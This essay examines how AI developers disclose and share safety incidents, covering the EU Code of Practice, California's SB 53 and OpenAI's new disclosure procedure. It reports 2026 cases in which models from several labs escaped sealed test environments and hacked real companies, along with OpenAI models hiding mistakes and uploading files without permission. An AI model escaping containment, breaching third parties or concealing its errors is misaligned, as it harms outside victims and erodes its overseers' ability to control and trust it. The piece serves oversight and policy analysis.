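*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks developers of these models for both kinds of evidence. Before release, a developer gathers "model-independent information", for example by reading research, studying other models on the market and reviewing incident databases. It also tests its own model. After release, it monitors the model in use, for example through user feedback and incident-reporting channels. Nothing in this suggests that either kind could replace the other.

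The Code lets a developer skip certain steps, including evaluation by independent outsiders, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already met the Code's requirements. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia article, the comparison depends on benchmark results and on characteristics such as the models' architecture, and developers typically have that information only for their own models.

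The drafters therefore trust a comparison only when the developer can see inside both systems, which rules out most competitors' products. Two models can also have very similar benchmark scores and architectures and still attract very different users, so these similarities are evidence about *f*, not *P*.

Developers who sign the Code must also report serious incidents to regulators, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days to report, but must alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

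SB 53 defines these incidents mainly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in that only exposed some data might not count. The state keeps individual reports confidential and plans to publish yearly anonymised summaries from 2027. Under both sets of rules, governments will learn about incidents quickly, but competitors will depend on governments to pass on the lessons.

### Did OpenAI's disclosure prompt the other searches?

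Events in the summer of 2026 tested whether one developer's disclosure helps others find their own failures. These failures involved models misbehaving in security tests, not customers misusing a product, but the companies published enough dates to make the sequence fairly easy to follow.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff didn't realise this until Hugging Face disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it. OpenAI had the logs, but it first learned from this public disclosure that there was something to find in them.

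OpenAI published its account on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began to search the records of its own security tests to see whether Claude had also reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. By the next day it had found three incidents. Anthropic said in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it started the review in response to OpenAI's incident, and repeated a month later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it.

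The claim is easy to believe because it is unflattering. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, had noticed any of the three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either, so no press report would have alerted anyone.

Routine checks would probably also have missed the three incidents, which involved only 6 of the 141,006 runs. A random check of 1% of the runs would have had a 6% chance of including any of those six. Anthropic later admitted that it had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had a reason to search all the runs it thought relevant, and it knew what to look for.

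The two companies' failures had different causes. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw, while Claude had used an internet connection that people had left open by mistake. Anthropic found its failure by checking whether any model had reached the internet, a broader question that applied to both companies. If it had checked only for OpenAI's flaw, it would have found nothing.

The search was fast but incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic found a set it had missed, which included a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no other cases as severe. A developer can only answer a question like this from its logs if it has kept them and searches the right ones.

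### How the news reached Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure reached the other developers less directly. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on 27 July. *Addressing Recent Incidents* states that Irregular reviewed all its relevant logs after working on the issue with one customer. It doesn't name the customer, but the dates suggest it was Anthropic. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI, whose disclosure had started the search, about a second incident in which OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website during Irregular's tests (OpenAI, 2026).

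Meta also learned of its incident from Irregular, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Irregular said it notified the relevant developers in late July, but this doesn't show whether Google already knew.

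| Incident | How the developer learned of it | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | Hugging Face's disclosure | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Its own search, after OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July |
| OpenAI, Irregular's tests | Irregular told it | 4 August |
| Meta, Irregular's tests | Irregular told it | 5 August |
| Google, Irregular's tests | Irregular says it told developers in late July | 18 September |

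Anthropic learned what to look for from public evidence, then used its own records to find out whether it had happened. But in the later cases, much of the evidence came from a supplier that worked for several developers and could see all their failures at once. The companion company may have such a supplier too. The firm that rents it a model may notice the same jailbreak in hundreds of apps before any single app's developer does.

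The later announcements are weaker evidence of a widespread problem than they seemed. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that the same supplier's mistake caused the incidents, which people had read as separate breakouts by different companies' models. Counting them as four independent failures would overestimate how often such environments leak. Irregular says the issue came from a single test scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of three different scenarios, unless Irregular means only the one in which a fictional company shared its name with a real one.

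Google said nothing publicly until the autumn because it didn't think the incidents warranted disclosure, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Google said that the incidents had caused the companies no harm and that Gemini had stopped each time it identified the systems as real. NASA made a similar judgement about the insulation that damaged a booster on the Atlantis flight. Whether or not Google's judgement was right, other developers could have used the information. But Irregular had already told the developers it thought were affected, so Google's silence mainly disadvantaged those that weren't Irregular's customers.

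Disclosures also gave developers material for new tests. Anthropic built simulations based on its own incidents and on incidents other companies had described, including parts of the attack on Hugging Face. In one simulation based on Anthropic's own incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. With the public accounts, Anthropic could measure the formula's *f* for a new kind of situation without waiting for another real attack. Anthropic cautions that behaviour in a simulation may not match what happens in the real world.

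### Liability, privacy and help to attackers

Besides embarrassment and the free-rider problem, developers have a legal reason to keep quiet, because a detailed account of a failure can be used as evidence in a lawsuit against them. US aviation offers a partial solution. NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report violations they didn't intend. But pilots who report their own mistakes usually describe near misses. If a chatbot has already harmed someone, a promise of confidentiality could keep the victim from getting compensation.

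Privacy is a harder obstacle to overcome. Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript of its models' attacks but held back the others to protect the organisations involved. It also agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and to let its employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. An outside investigator can read confidential material and publish only its conclusions, which other developers can trust more than the company's own summary.

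This would be much harder to do with companion chats, in which people describe their marriages and illnesses. A company could instead publish counts by type of conversation, as Anthropic does, but counts leave out the details a tester would need to recreate the problem.

Publication can also help attackers, because a working jailbreak is as useful to them as to other developers. The usual response is to tell the affected companies first and publish after they have fixed the flaw. Irregular says it had resolved the issue before the first public disclosure, so there was no longer an active flaw to protect. It still held back its own report until all the customers concerned had commented publicly, and outsiders waited weeks for the explanation that connected the incidents.

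### New procedures in September 2026

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and announced a new procedure for disclosing future ones. Under the procedure, as Fried and Sabin describe it, any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI will publish cases within six business days if they are ready and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those that involve other companies, will take longer. Employees can appeal to senior leadership if the teams overrule them.

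This is much more specific than the 2022 recommendations, and OpenAI says it will lean towards publishing even when it isn't sure an incident matters. But the earliest of the six incidents happened the previous October, about eleven months before the announcement, and a six-day deadline doesn't help with incidents that nobody has noticed or flagged. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* called the process a step in the right direction but noted that it "remains internal and voluntary".

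The procedure also covers only part of what a new developer wants to know. OpenAI found all six incidents during training or evaluation. They all involve things models did on their own, such as hiding mistakes or uploading files without permission. The companion company could use them to write tests, but it wouldn't learn from them what customers ask for or how often. Anthropic has promised a regular process of its own, with clear criteria for what it reports about its models' behaviour and when.

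The same week, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports. Anthropic and Google didn't immediately respond to requests for comment. Competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves, but Lehane said the three companies didn't need an exemption to coordinate on safety, and pointed to the airlines as a precedent.

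Two US senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, have nevertheless proposed a narrow exemption. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. It leaves out most of what a company that makes AI companions would want to discuss with its competitors, such as users who become emotionally dependent. Congress is unlikely to pass it before the end of the year. Lehane may be right that warning a rival about a flaw is already legal, but an agreement to delay new models would be much riskier, and a cautious lawyer might advise against both until Congress or a court clarifies the law.

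Outsiders can sometimes detect misuse without a company disclosing it. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found signs of AI agents trying to hack the website of Canada's national library and archives in May and June. Transluce said the attempts resembled earlier activity that it had traced to OpenAI, but it wasn't confident enough to attribute them to the company. It told the Canadian government on 28 September. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had given an initial briefing to Canadian officials.
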